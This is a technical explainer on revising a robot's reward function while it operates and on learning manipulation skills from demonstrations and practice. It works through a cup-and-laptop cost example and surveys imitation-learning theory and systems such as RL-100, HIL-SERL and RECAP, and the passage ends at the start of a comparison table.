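# Revising a robot's reward function in operation, and learning robot skills from demonstrations and practice

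## What is a robot's reward function, and what changes when it is revised?

A robot's reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what the robot does, with higher numbers for better behaviour. Engineers use it to state a task in a form that a computer can optimise, such as reaching the far side of the table by a short path while keeping a cup upright. If the sign is reversed, the rule is called a cost, and lower numbers are better. Reward revision means changing the rule after the robot has started operating, usually because the first version left something out or because the person beside the robot wants the job done differently. Whether the robot's behaviour then changes depends on how it selects its movements. Some robots compute with the reward function as they move, many others used it only in training, and some never had one.

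The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a machine can learn what to do from a numerical score. Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup across a table with an open laptop on it. The *state* is the situation at one moment, which here means the arm's joint positions and velocities and the locations of the cup and laptop. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as applying a set of motor torques. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does. The reward function gives a number at each step, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers over the whole carry.

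A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count in that sum:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, passing over the laptop twenty steps from now counts for about 12 per cent of what it would count now, compared with 82 per cent with γ = 0.99. A low discount factor can therefore make a robot give the laptop too little weight even when its reward function is sound. A carry with a definite end does not need discounting, so the worked example below leaves it out.

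The *value function* estimates the total future reward from a state, or from an action taken in a state, on the assumption that the robot follows a particular policy from there on. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big],$$

where π is the policy, *s* the starting state, *a* an action, and 𝔼 an average over whatever chance is involved. Reward concerns the present step and value concerns the prospects. An arm one step short of the laptop may have collected nothing but good rewards so far, and the value of its state is already poor.

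### The cup and the laptop

The scene is a standard one in research on robots that work near people. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, used it in simulation and then with a real seven-jointed arm. In the simulation the robot's initial objective counted only the length of the path, so the robot set off in a straight line over the laptop, and the simulated person had to push it away. They write the task part of the reward as a weighted sum:

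$$r = \theta \cdot \phi = \theta_1 \phi_1 + \theta_2 \phi_2 + \dots$$

Each φ is a *feature*, a measured quantity used in the reward, and each θ is a *weight*, which sets how much that feature counts. (Their full formula also subtracts a penalty for the person's effort, so a robot that needs constant pushing scores badly.) If the features depend only on the state, the score of a whole path is the weighted sum of each feature's total along it, so a short list of these totals is enough to score the path.

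Suppose the arm can take either of two paths, with invented numbers. Path A runs 1.0 metre straight across the table, and the cup spends 0.8 seconds above the laptop. Path B runs 1.4 metres around the laptop, and the cup is never above it. With the weight on length fixed at 1, the costs of the two paths are as follows.

| Weight on laptop exposure | Cost of path A | Cost of path B | Cheaper path |
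|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.16 | 1.40 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.40 | 1.40 | tie |
| 1.0 | 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 1.80 | 1.40 | B |

The robot switches to path B when the laptop weight rises above 0.5, because path B is 0.4 metres longer but reduces the laptop's exposure by 0.8 seconds, and 0.4 divided by 0.8 is 0.5. At that weight, avoiding one second of exposure justifies half a metre of extra travel. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so doubling both does not change the choice. Some revisions that change the ratio also leave the robot's behaviour the same. For example, raising only the laptop weight from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the penalty for each second of exposure, but the robot still follows the same path.

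The weight at which the robot switches paths also depends on which paths are available. Suppose there is also a path C, which is 1.15 metres long and passes over a corner of the laptop for 0.3 seconds. The robot then switches from A to C at a weight of 0.3 and from C to B at about 0.83. With a continuous range of paths, increasing the weight would tend to move the cup gradually away from the laptop.

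Revising the reward function changes the weights but not the totals for each path. Path A is still 1.0 metre and 0.8 seconds. A robot that already has these totals can work out its new preference with a few multiplications.

Besides changing the weights, a revision can add or redefine a feature, or rewrite the code that computes the reward. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) also use the laptop example in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, and in one of their test cases the laptop matters only while the robot carries an open cup. A single weight on laptop exposure can't express that condition, because it would apply to closed cups too. They also point out that one movement can change many features. A person who drags the arm away from the laptop also changes the arm's posture, the length of its path and its distance from the table edge.

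Pushing the arm does not by itself revise the reward. Under impedance control, a common way of making arms safe to touch, the arm yields to the hand like a spring and returns to its planned path once the person lets go. The objective stays the same, so the plan does too. Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence about the weights, and a changed weight affects the robot's motion beyond the spot where the person pushed. A robot that has learned from a push to carry the cup lower over one table will also carry it lower over the next.

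### Why the edit leaves an ordinary trained policy unchanged

Robots learn policies from demonstrations, practice, or both. A *demonstration* is an example of the task, which a person gives by controlling the robot remotely or guiding its arm. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses the word for guiding the arm through the entire task, and reserves *correction* for a push, pull or twist that fixes part of a motion. *Behaviour cloning* trains a network to reproduce the demonstrated actions and needs no reward function. *Practice* is the robot's own attempts at the task. A reward function scores these attempts, and a learning algorithm uses the scored attempts to improve the policy.

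A cloned policy never had a reward to edit. A policy learned by practice did, but the reward was used only during training. In policy-gradient methods, the robot tries the task, and the algorithm adds up the reward from each attempt and adjusts the network's parameters so that actions with high returns become more probable. The reward determines the direction and size of those adjustments. After training, the network uses its parameters to compute commands from camera images and joint angles, without using the reward. If someone then changes the laptop weight from 0.2 to 1 in the reward code, the parameters stay the same, and the robot carries the cup over the laptop as before.

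*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) builds a much broader argument on this mechanism. It argues that reward strengthens certain actions in certain situations, and that a trained agent need not pursue reward itself. A 2023 note limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn by trial and error without a model of the world. People disagree about what very capable agents would come to pursue, but the narrow point about the cup doesn't depend on the answer, because a network cannot respond to a number it never receives.

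A stored value function becomes outdated when the reward weights change. For example, if a robot is halfway along path A, with 0.5 metres and 0.4 seconds of exposure still to come, the value of that state is −0.58 under the old weights and −0.90 under the new ones. An estimator that learned the old value will keep returning it. To correct it by experience alone, the robot has to go back to that state, act from it and collect the new reward, possibly many times.

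### Where a new reward can take effect

A planning robot has a model of how the arm and the cup move. It compares possible paths and takes the one with the highest total reward. When the reward's weights change, the robot searches again with the same model. Losey and colleagues rerun a trajectory optimiser after each change, and the same simple low-level controller follows the new path. They wanted answers within milliseconds to seconds, so they had to simplify the problem. In the exact version, the robot reasons about every set of weights the person might have in mind, and they cite solvers that could not finish even a toy problem with four state dimensions within one second. Model predictive control, which plans a short sequence of actions, executes the first and plans again, starts using a new reward at the next planning cycle.

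**Policies that take the reward as an input.** For the cup, the network could take the two weights as inputs along with the camera image. A reward function of any other form must first be converted into a short list of numbers. In Functional Reward Encoding, one method that Di Ventura and colleagues describe, an encoder network compresses a sample of states and their rewards into such a list. When the reward is revised, the robot recomputes the list once and the policy's parameters stay the same. Di Ventura and colleagues use the term *instant extraction* for methods in which the computation needed to obtain the new policy does not grow with the number of behaviours that the network holds. Successor features, which are stored totals of each feature that a policy is expected to accumulate, offer a related shortcut. The computation is done earlier, in training across a wide range of rewards,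 and the quality of the result depends on that range. If laptop exposure never varied in training, the network could not have learned how to respond to a higher laptop weight.

A revised reward can be used to filter the proposals of a frozen policy, which is a trained policy whose parameters no longer change. Many such policies can produce several different proposals for the same situation. The robot can draw a batch, score each proposal under the revised reward and execute the best, all before the next movement if the scoring is quick. The filter can only choose among the policy's proposals, so if they all cross the laptop, even a very large weight on the laptop will only select the shortest crossing. The first few centimetres of paths A and B may also look equally harmless, so the score has to account for what comes later. That requires a model to predict the consequences, or a value function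 that fits the new reward.

**In further training**, the new reward is used as the old one was, to score attempts so that the algorithm can adjust the network's parameters. The robot can make new attempts, or the engineers can recompute the rewards of recorded ones and train on those. Of the four routes, only this one changes the policy network itself, and it can produce a detour that the old policy would never have proposed. It is also the slow route, because one pass over the laptop under the new reward yields one more piece of evidence, and a dependable change of behaviour usually takes many.

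A single robot can combine these arrangements. If a planner routes the arm and a frozen network closes the fingers around the cup, increasing the laptop's weight in the reward will change the arm's path but not the grip. Someone revising a robot's reward therefore needs to find out which parts of the robot take the reward as an input before choosing a new weight.

### Three meanings of "real time"

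Authors use "real time" to mean quite different speeds, so claims about revising a reward in operation are hard to compare without knowing which speed each author means.

In the strictest sense, revising a reward in operation means revising it *within a control step*. A robot's controller sends motor commands in a fast loop, often tens or hundreds of times a second, and a reward that acts at this speed changes the next command. The reward can act this fast through an input to the policy, or through a filter or planner that finishes its computation within the step.

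*Within the current task* is looser. The robot may briefly follow the old plan, as long as the rest of the task follows the new reward. Losey and colleagues have this sense in mind. Each carry in their first user study lasted 15 seconds, and an early push was meant to improve the rest of the carry.

A revision made *between attempts* leaves the current carry unchanged and affects the next one. Further training normally happens at this point. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018), a plain-language account of the earlier stage of the same research, contrasts the goal of completing the current task correctly with the goal of many earlier methods, which was to do better next time. Waiting for the next attempt may be perfectly acceptable for crockery that the robot moves every day, but it doesn't help when the robot is already carrying a full cup toward a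 laptop.

How quickly a robot must replan depends on the scene. At half a metre per second, with the laptop in the middle of path A, the cup reaches the laptop's edge 0.6 seconds after the start. If the laptop weight rises to 1 just as the arm sets off, a planner that needs 0.1 seconds finishes well before then. If the planner needs a full second, the cup is already over the middle of the laptop when the new plan is ready. Going straight on from there adds 0.5 metres of travel and 0.4 seconds over the laptop, a total penalty of 0.90. Suppose that turning aside would add 0.8 metres and 0.2 seconds, a total of 1.00. The robot goes straight on, which is correct under its new reward. For it to turn aside at that point, the laptop weight would have to exceed 1.5, three times what would have been enough at the start.

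## What can a robot learn from demonstrations alone?

Many robot arms now learn their skills entirely by copying people. Copying can produce a reliable skill from about an hour of recorded work, as long as the robot stays in situations like the recorded ones. However, the recordings show what the person did but not why, so the robot has to infer any reward that someone might later want to revise.

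### From recordings to a working policy

Behaviour cloning starts with a person controlling the arm. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, used a common arrangement in which the operator moves a "leader" arm by hand and a "follower" arm copies the motion. Thirty times a second, the software records images from two cameras, the arm's joint positions and the commanded positions. A 17-second demonstration gives about 500 pairs of observation *o* and action *a*, and 200 demonstrations gave 102,792 pairs.

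Training is then ordinary supervised learning. A network with parameters ψ predicts an action from each observation, and in the simplest version the loss is the average squared gap between the predicted and recorded actions:

$$L(\psi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\psi(o_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

The learning algorithm adjusts ψ to make this loss small. The engineers then freeze the network and send its outputs to the motors. The loss does not measure whether the task succeeded. An error of two degrees counts the same when the gripper is moving through open air as when it is closing.

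Squared error also goes wrong when people do the same task in different ways. Suppose half the demonstrators carry the cup around the left side of the laptop and half around the right. The prediction with the smallest average squared gap is the mean of the two, which passes straight over the laptop. A diffusion policy avoids this by learning to remove noise from action sequences. When it runs, it starts from random numbers and cleans them up over several steps. Apart from the lettering, *Score and Distribution Matching Policy* (2024) gives one step as

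$$a^{k-1} = \alpha_k\big(a^k - c_k\, n_\psi(a^k, k, o)\big) + \sigma_k z,$$

where *aᵏ* is the action sequence at noise level *k*, *n* is the network's estimate of the noise in it, *z* is fresh random noise, and α, *c* and σ are preset constants. Some starting numbers end up as a left-hand path and others as a right-hand one, and few end up in between. *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which introduced the method, reports an average improvement of 46.9 per cent over earlier methods across 15 tasks. Flow-matching policies also start from random numbers, but their network predicts a direction in which to move them, often in fewer steps.

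Most current policies predict a *chunk*, a sequence of actions that the robot executes before it observes again. *Crossway Diffusion* (2023) describes this cycle of executing, observing and predicting for diffusion policies. One reason to use chunks is that a large model can be too slow to compute a new action at every control step. The largest model in Cowling's experiment stalled the arm for 0.17 seconds, or about five control steps, at each new chunk. However, chunks also make the robot slower to react. Another policy in the experiment executed 100 actions per chunk, or 3.3 seconds of motion. Path A from the cup example takes 2 seconds at half a metre per second, so the robot could finish carrying the cup before that policy received a new observation.

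### How small errors compound

A cloned policy trains on situations the demonstrator encountered, but its own actions can lead it into different ones. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) works out how much this mismatch can worsen the policy's performance.

Let the task last *T* steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Let *e* be the policy's average error rate per step, measured in the demonstrator's situations. Until its first mistake, the policy is still in those situations, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is at most the error rate at that step. After a mistake the arm may be somewhere that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong, at a cost of at most *T*. The error rates of all the steps add up to *eT*, so the total extra cost is at most

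$$eT \times T = eT^2.$$

With *e* = 0.01 and *T* = 100 the bound is 100, the highest cost that any policy could run up. A policy can actually reach it. An average error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps is compatible with a certain mistake at the first step and none afterwards, and if that mistake is fatal, all 100 steps are lost. If the policy instead has an even 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each step, the expected cost is

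$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \big(1 - 0.99^t\big) \approx 37.$$

If each mistake cost only the step on which it happened, the expected cost would be 1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The robot first trains on ordinary demonstrations and then runs its own policy. The expert labels each situation the robot reached with the action they would have taken. The robot adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains again, and repeats the cycle. After some rounds, the data include the situations that the robot's own errors lead to and the actions that recover from them.

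The cost now grows only linearly with the number of steps, *T*. Suppose *e* is the error rate in the situations the learner itself encounters, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If we start from a run in which the expert takes every step and hand the steps to the learner one at a time, each handover adds at most *u*, and only when the learner errs, so *T* handovers add at most *uTe*. If the expert can repair any slip at a total cost of 3, the bound for the same *e* and *T* is 3.

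That improvement depends on mistakes being repairable. Once the cup has spilled, no expert can undo the spill, so *u* may be as large as *T* and the bound is back to *eT*². DAgger also needs an expert who can name the right action in many situations, often without having the controls. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this is costly or impossible in many applications. Most practitioners still clone from a fixed set of recordings.

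### When the length of the task matters less, and when it matters more

Foster and colleagues showed that plain cloning can do much better than the *T*² argument suggests. They use the log loss, which penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the recorded action. Ross and Bagnell's inequality still holds, but training with this loss gives a stronger guarantee to put into it. Instead of limiting the error at each step, it limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert *anywhere* in the run. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the shortfall in total reward is at most

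$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where *R* is the largest possible total reward, |Π| the number of candidate policies, *n* the number of demonstrations and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task does not appear. If the robot can earn up to 1 at every step, *R* equals *T* and the shortfall grows linearly, as it does with DAgger.

The result holds only if the expert's policy is among the candidates, so the network must be able to represent it. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all robot networks do, because log |Π| grows with *T* if each step has separate parameters. If the expert's choices vary at random, the error falls only with the square root of the number of demonstrations. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the imitator did no worse on longer tasks.

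Robot commands are harder to imitate because they are real numbers. A network that should output a joint angle of 31.4 degrees will be off by some fraction of a degree, so it practically never takes exactly the expert's action, and a guarantee about the chance of any departure doesn't help. The small error matters if it grows, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that it can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. For example, a 1-millimetre error that grows by 5 per cent per step reaches about 13 centimetres after 100 steps.

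Their proof uses two systems that a learner can't tell apart using the demonstrations. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, so a learner that imitates closely enough to score well in training must destabilise one of them. The theorem assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics, gets no further interaction, and produces a smooth policy that has at most simple added noise and reacts afresh at every step. This worst-case result shows that such systems exist, but not that a typical arm is one. The walker in Foster and colleagues' experiment also had continuous actions.

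Chunked and diffusion policies fall outside those assumptions, and Simchowitz and colleagues found that both reduced the error in simulation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why chunks help. The error grows exponentially because a slightly wrong network repeatedly reacts to its own deviations. During a chunk the network doesn't react, so the deviations shrink if the system is stable without feedback. An arm that follows position commands through a fast low-level controller is roughly such a system. For systems without this stability, Zhang and colleagues prove that it is enough to add noise to the expert's commands during some of the demonstrations, so that the recordings show the expert correcting small deviations and no one has to label the learner's mistakes afterwards.

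### How many demonstrations does a skill take?

Cowling's experiment gives an unusually detailed answer for one task on one low-cost arm. The robot had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations and scored 1,340 attempts on the real arm. Two of them, ACT (a transformer network) and Diffusion Policy, learned the task from scratch. The other two, SmolVLA and π0.5, had already been trained on data from many other tasks. They are vision-language-action models, which are large networks that take images and an instruction and output robot actions. The table gives successes out of attempts in the main comparison.

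| Policy | 12 demos | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5 | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

Pretraining helped a lot when there were few demonstrations. With 12, the pretrained model, π0.5, reached the ball in 27 of 40 attempts, while ACT usually closed its gripper on empty space. With 100, ACT almost always reached the ball, and π0.5's remaining failures were mostly in grasping it.

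ACT's lead at the right of the table is less certain. With 40 attempts per cell, Cowling could not distinguish gaps smaller than about 25 percentage points, and he tested the two policies on different days in different light. He also trained each policy for a fixed number of steps regardless of the amount of data, so training used each frame about 17 times less often with 200 demonstrations than with 12. Under-training may therefore explain the flat stretch in π0.5's results. The fine-tuning method affected π0.5's success more than the number of demonstrations did. For the results in the table, Cowling trained the whole part of the network that produces actions. When he trained only small adapters, amounting to 0.07 per cent of the model, π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts.

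A robot can learn from far less data if its designers build in more of the task's structure. Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, taught a robot arm 1,000 tasks from one demonstration each. The demonstrations took 17 hours to record. Their system replays stored demonstrations rather than cloning behaviour. It retrieves the one that best matches the instruction and the object's shape and position, moves the gripper to the corresponding starting position, and repeats the recorded motion. It succeeded in 78.25 per cent of attempts on the demonstrated tasks and 68 per cent on 100 new ones with unfamiliar objects. In a smaller comparison, it did better with three demonstrations per task than every alternative, including behaviour cloning, did with 50.

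The replay is also the system's main weakness. The arm cannot adjust the motion once it starts, so small misalignments ruin tasks such as inserting a plug. Folding cloth often fails because the cloth doesn't move as it did in the recording. The system also cannot blend two demonstrations when the right motion lies between them. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect a single cloned policy to outperform the system once data are plentiful, because cloning can use what many demonstrations have in common.

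### What a demonstration leaves out

In Cowling's demonstrations, the operator usually paused before moving, for a median of 2.8 seconds, though the pause had nothing to do with the ball. Diffusion Policy trained on those recordings failed to start moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the pauses from the same demonstrations, it failed to start in 15 of 150. SmolVLA, which he trained only on the uncut recordings, failed to start in 94 of 200.

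A likely cause is that these two policies predict only about 1.6 seconds ahead, so at the start of most demonstrations they were trained only to stay still, whereas ACT's 3.3-second chunks usually included the robot starting to move. This explanation is incomplete, since π0.5 predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA and never froze. Still, the loss gave equal weight to copying the wait and the grasp, although a person watching would have known that only the grasp mattered.

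Demonstrations also contain little about recovery, because a competent demonstrator seldom fails. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this the main issue with the supervised approach. How well a model recovers can then depend on the random seed used in training. Two of Cowling's Diffusion Policy models, trained on the same 100 demonstrations with different seeds, nearly always missed the first grasp. One recovered well enough to reach the ball in 7 of 10 attempts, and the other did so in 2 of 20.

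Cloning doesn't train a policy to do better than the person it copies, because the loss is lowest when the network reproduces the demonstrated actions, including hesitations and detours. ACT's successful runs lasted a median of 16.5 seconds, about as long as the average demonstration. A policy can get faster or steadier by chance, but deliberate improvement requires some measure of what counts as better, which practice with a reward supplies.

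### Inferring a reward from the demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would have been a good choice, instead of copying the demonstrated actions. *An Invitation to Imitation* describes the version for robots that plan, which finds a cost function that leads the planner to mimic the expert. A typical method guesses the weights of the reward function's features, computes the best behaviour under those weights, compares its feature totals with the demonstrator's, then adjusts the weights and repeats.

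A person can revise the inferred reward, and the robot can apply it where no demonstration exists. Suppose the person always carries the cup along path B, which is 1.4 metres long and avoids the laptop, and the robot infers a laptop weight of 1. If its planner then finds a 1.2-metre path that also avoids the laptop, the robot will take it, whereas a clone would keep to path B. Inferring a reward takes a lot of computation, however, because the robot must solve another planning or reinforcement-learning problem for every new guess at the weights. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that this turns the fairly easy problem of imitation into the repeated solution of a hard one, and proposes to shorten the search by using the states that the expert visited. Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem also still applies when the robot infers a reward, unless the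 robot can interact with its environment.

A deeper problem is that many rewards can fit the same demonstrations but produce different behaviour elsewhere. In the earlier example of three paths across the table, with the weight on length fixed at 1, a person who takes path B shows only that the laptop weight is above about 0.83, the point at which B has a lower total penalty than the path over the laptop's corner. Weights of 1 and 10 both fit. Suppose that on another table the direct path is still 1.0 metre with 0.8 seconds of exposure, but the only way around is 3.0 metres. With a weight of 1, the direct path has a penalty of 1.8, so the robot crosses the laptop. With a weight of 10, the penalty is 9.0, so the robot goes around.

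Features that always occur together cause a similar problem. If the laptop sits on a mat of the same size, every path spends as much time above one as the other, so the demonstration constrains only the sum of their weights. The robot can't tell whether to protect the laptop or the mat until someone separates them.

Some of the ambiguity would survive any number of demonstrations of the carry. Take any function Φ of the state, such as progress toward the far side of the table, and add its change at each step to the reward:

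$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

When the extra term is summed over a whole carry, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). This total is the same for every path between the same two points, so it doesn't change how those paths rank, and the choice of path can't show whether the reward includes the extra term. A reward of zero everywhere also fits every demonstration, because it makes all paths equally good. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore needs another rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

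Varied demonstrations narrow the range of possible weights. If the person goes straight across on the second table, the laptop weight must be below 2.5. Combined with the first demonstration, this puts it between 0.83 and 2.5. But this reasoning assumes people always take the path they think best. If the same person, in a hurry, once takes path A on the first table, that choice implies a weight below 0.3, and no single weight fits all three demonstrations. The robot then has to treat some of the choices as mistakes, and the weight it infers will depend on how often it assumes people make mistakes.

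## What does practice add, and what does it cost?

With practice, a policy can become faster and more reliable than the demonstrations it started from. But practice takes robot time, and somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt and judge whether it succeeded.

### The pendulum that copying could not swing up

In *Learning tasks from a single demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) gave a humanlike robot arm one human demonstration of a pendulum swing-up, in which the hand moves to swing a hanging pendulum upright. The companion paper, *Robot learning from demonstration* (1997), reports that mimicking the demonstrated motion was not adequate. A pendulum gains energy only if each push comes at the right moment, so it can fall short of the top if the arm lags slightly behind the person's path or grips the pendulum differently.

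The robot instead learned a reward function from the demonstration and a model of the task from its own repeated attempts. A planner used both to compute a movement that suited the robot's arm. Schaal (1997) compared learning methods and found that, in general nonlinear problems, a demonstration significantly sped up only the methods that learn a model. In his experiment, a robot learned to balance a pole in a single trial after watching a person do it for 30 seconds.

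With this arrangement, the robot can keep what it learned from practice when the reward changes, because the model describes the pendulum and not the goal. Most of the current systems described below have no such model and store only in the policy network what they learned from practice.

### RL-100, from imitation to practice on the robot

In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms on eight tasks, including pouring, folding a towel, bowling and assembling a cardboard box. They started with a diffusion policy cloned from teleoperated demonstrations. For seven of the tasks, the main reward was 1 when a supervisor pressed a key to mark success and 0 otherwise. They also added a small penalty for every time step and another for jerky movement. For the eighth task, pushing a T-shaped block into position, the reward at each step depended on how far the block was from its target.

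After imitation comes reinforcement learning on stored attempts. The robot runs its policy, the attempts go into a growing collection, and the algorithm trains on that collection while the arm stands still. The training depends on the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from the same situation. The objective, which comes from an algorithm called PPO, is in its standard form

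$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big],$$

where *A* is the advantage and ρ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding any further increase once a good action has become 20 per cent more probable. This caution makes sense with stored data, which contain little evidence about actions far from those the robot tried. Lei and colleagues treat each denoising step of the diffusion policy as a small decision and give every step the advantage of the final action.

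They also use *offline policy evaluation* to estimate from stored data how well a changed policy would perform, and they accept or reject the update based on that estimate. Some bad updates can then be rejected without running them on the arm, although the estimate can be wrong.

In the last stage, the robot practises with its current policy, and the algorithm trains on the new attempts with the same objective. This is meant to remove the rare failures that remain. Lei and colleagues also train a version of the policy that needs one denoising step instead of ten, so the robot can react faster. The table gives success rates in per cent, nearly all from 50 attempts.

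| Task | Imitation | After training on stored attempts | After further practice on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 64 | 90 | 100 |
| Bowling | 80 | 88 | 100 |
| Pouring | 48 | 92 | 100 |
| Folding a towel | 68 | 94 | 100 |
| Unscrewing | 70 | 94 | 100 |
| Placing an orange in a juicer | 88 | 94 | 100 |
| Removing the orange | 76 | 86 | 100 |
| Folding a box | 48 | 96 | 100 |
| Mean | 67.8 | 91.8 | 100 |

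The paper's headline figure of 1,000 successes in 1,000 attempts combines 450 attempts with the ten-step policy and 550 with the one-step policy. The evidence for a single task is weaker, since 50 successes in a row show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 6 per cent. For the towel, where the one-step policy succeeded in all 250 attempts, the limit is 1.2 per cent. For safety reasons, Lei and colleagues did not run the one-step policy on removing the orange.

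The direct comparison of speed with teleoperators covers only the block-pushing task. In the time the robot took for 20 successes, the expert who had recorded the demonstrations managed 17 and a beginner 13. The time for box folding also fell, from 65.1 seconds with one of the imitation policies to 41.4 seconds with the final policy, but part of that gain comes from the one-step policy and a camera representation that needs less computation. The robot's behavior also became more efficient, with the number of control steps falling from 1,266 to 832.

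Across the eight tasks, people recorded 804 demonstrations in 12.5 hours. The robots then made 3,965 attempts in 45.3 hours for the stored collection and 3,037 attempts in 39.5 hours in the last stage. Altogether, data collection took about 12 hours per task. The last stage took nearly as long as the one before it, although Lei and colleagues call it brief. It raised the mean success rate by 8 points, compared with 24 for the earlier stage. Whether those 8 points are worth the time depends on how serious a failure would be.

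Without retraining, the policies succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts on average after changes such as a different surface or water instead of nuts. After larger changes, they needed another one to three hours of training, and even then pouring into a container of a new shape succeeded in only 60 per cent of attempts.

### Taking over during practice

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a method that puts more of the human effort into the practice itself. An operator watches the robot and can take over at any moment with a hand controller. The algorithm trains on these corrections, 20 to 30 initial demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations, so the few early successes don't disappear among the failures.

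The reward is 1 when a trained image classifier detects success, and 0 otherwise. A value function spreads this single reward back over the earlier actions. After each recorded step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the action toward

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where *Q* is the estimated value of an action in a state, and *s′* and *a′* are the next state and action. The last action before success acquires a value near 1, the one before it a value near γ, and so on. The discount therefore gives the policy a reason to hurry, even though the reward contains no term for time.

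Luo and colleagues report nearly perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on tasks such as assembling a computer motherboard and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Imitation policies that they trained on the same amount of human data succeeded about half as often and were 1.8 times slower, but these policies did not get the robot time that the practising robot had. Lei and colleagues add that experiments of this kind typically keep the tasks short and restrict the arm's movements, for instance by limiting wrist rotation. These restrictions make practice safer and quicker, but it is uncertain how well the same amount of practice would work for a task like folding a box.

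### Labelling actions as better or worse

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trains a large vision-language-action model through practice. The method, RECAP, gives the policy one extra input, a label that marks each recorded action as good or bad. This avoids computing the probability of an action, which is difficult for the flow-matching network that generates the model's movements.

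The labels come from a simple reward. Each step costs 1, success ends the attempt at no further cost, and failure adds a large penalty. In a successful attempt, the value of a state is therefore minus the number of steps still to go. The advantage of an action compares the value before it with what happened over the next *N* steps:

$$A = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} r_{t+i} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take another 100 steps. If it predicts 80 more after ten steps, the robot is ahead of schedule and the advantage is 100 − 10 − 80 = 10. If the robot has dropped the shirt and the prediction is now 130, the advantage is −40. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold for the task receive the label "positive", and the rest receive "negative". The engineers also label every human correction "positive", assuming the operator's action was good. The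 policy trains on all of these actions, so the failures also serve as data. When the policy runs, the engineers set the label to "positive".

For T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues collected 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds, without corrections. The success rate passed 90 per cent after the first round, and throughput, the number of items folded per hour, rose by half over the two rounds. Box assembly took 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections per round. Its throughput fell after the first round but reached twice the starting level after the second. In the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved failures.

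In another experiment, Amin and colleagues did something close to a reward revision. They tightened the definition of success, so that a folded T-shirt counted only if its collar was centred and faced up, and they laid the shirt out in a way that often made the existing policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no new demonstrations or corrections, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. If no attempt ran past the 200-second limit, the training attempts took at most 67 robot-hours, not counting resets. The result covers only one shirt in one starting position.

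The systems divide the work between people and robots differently.

| | RL-100 | HIL-SERL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
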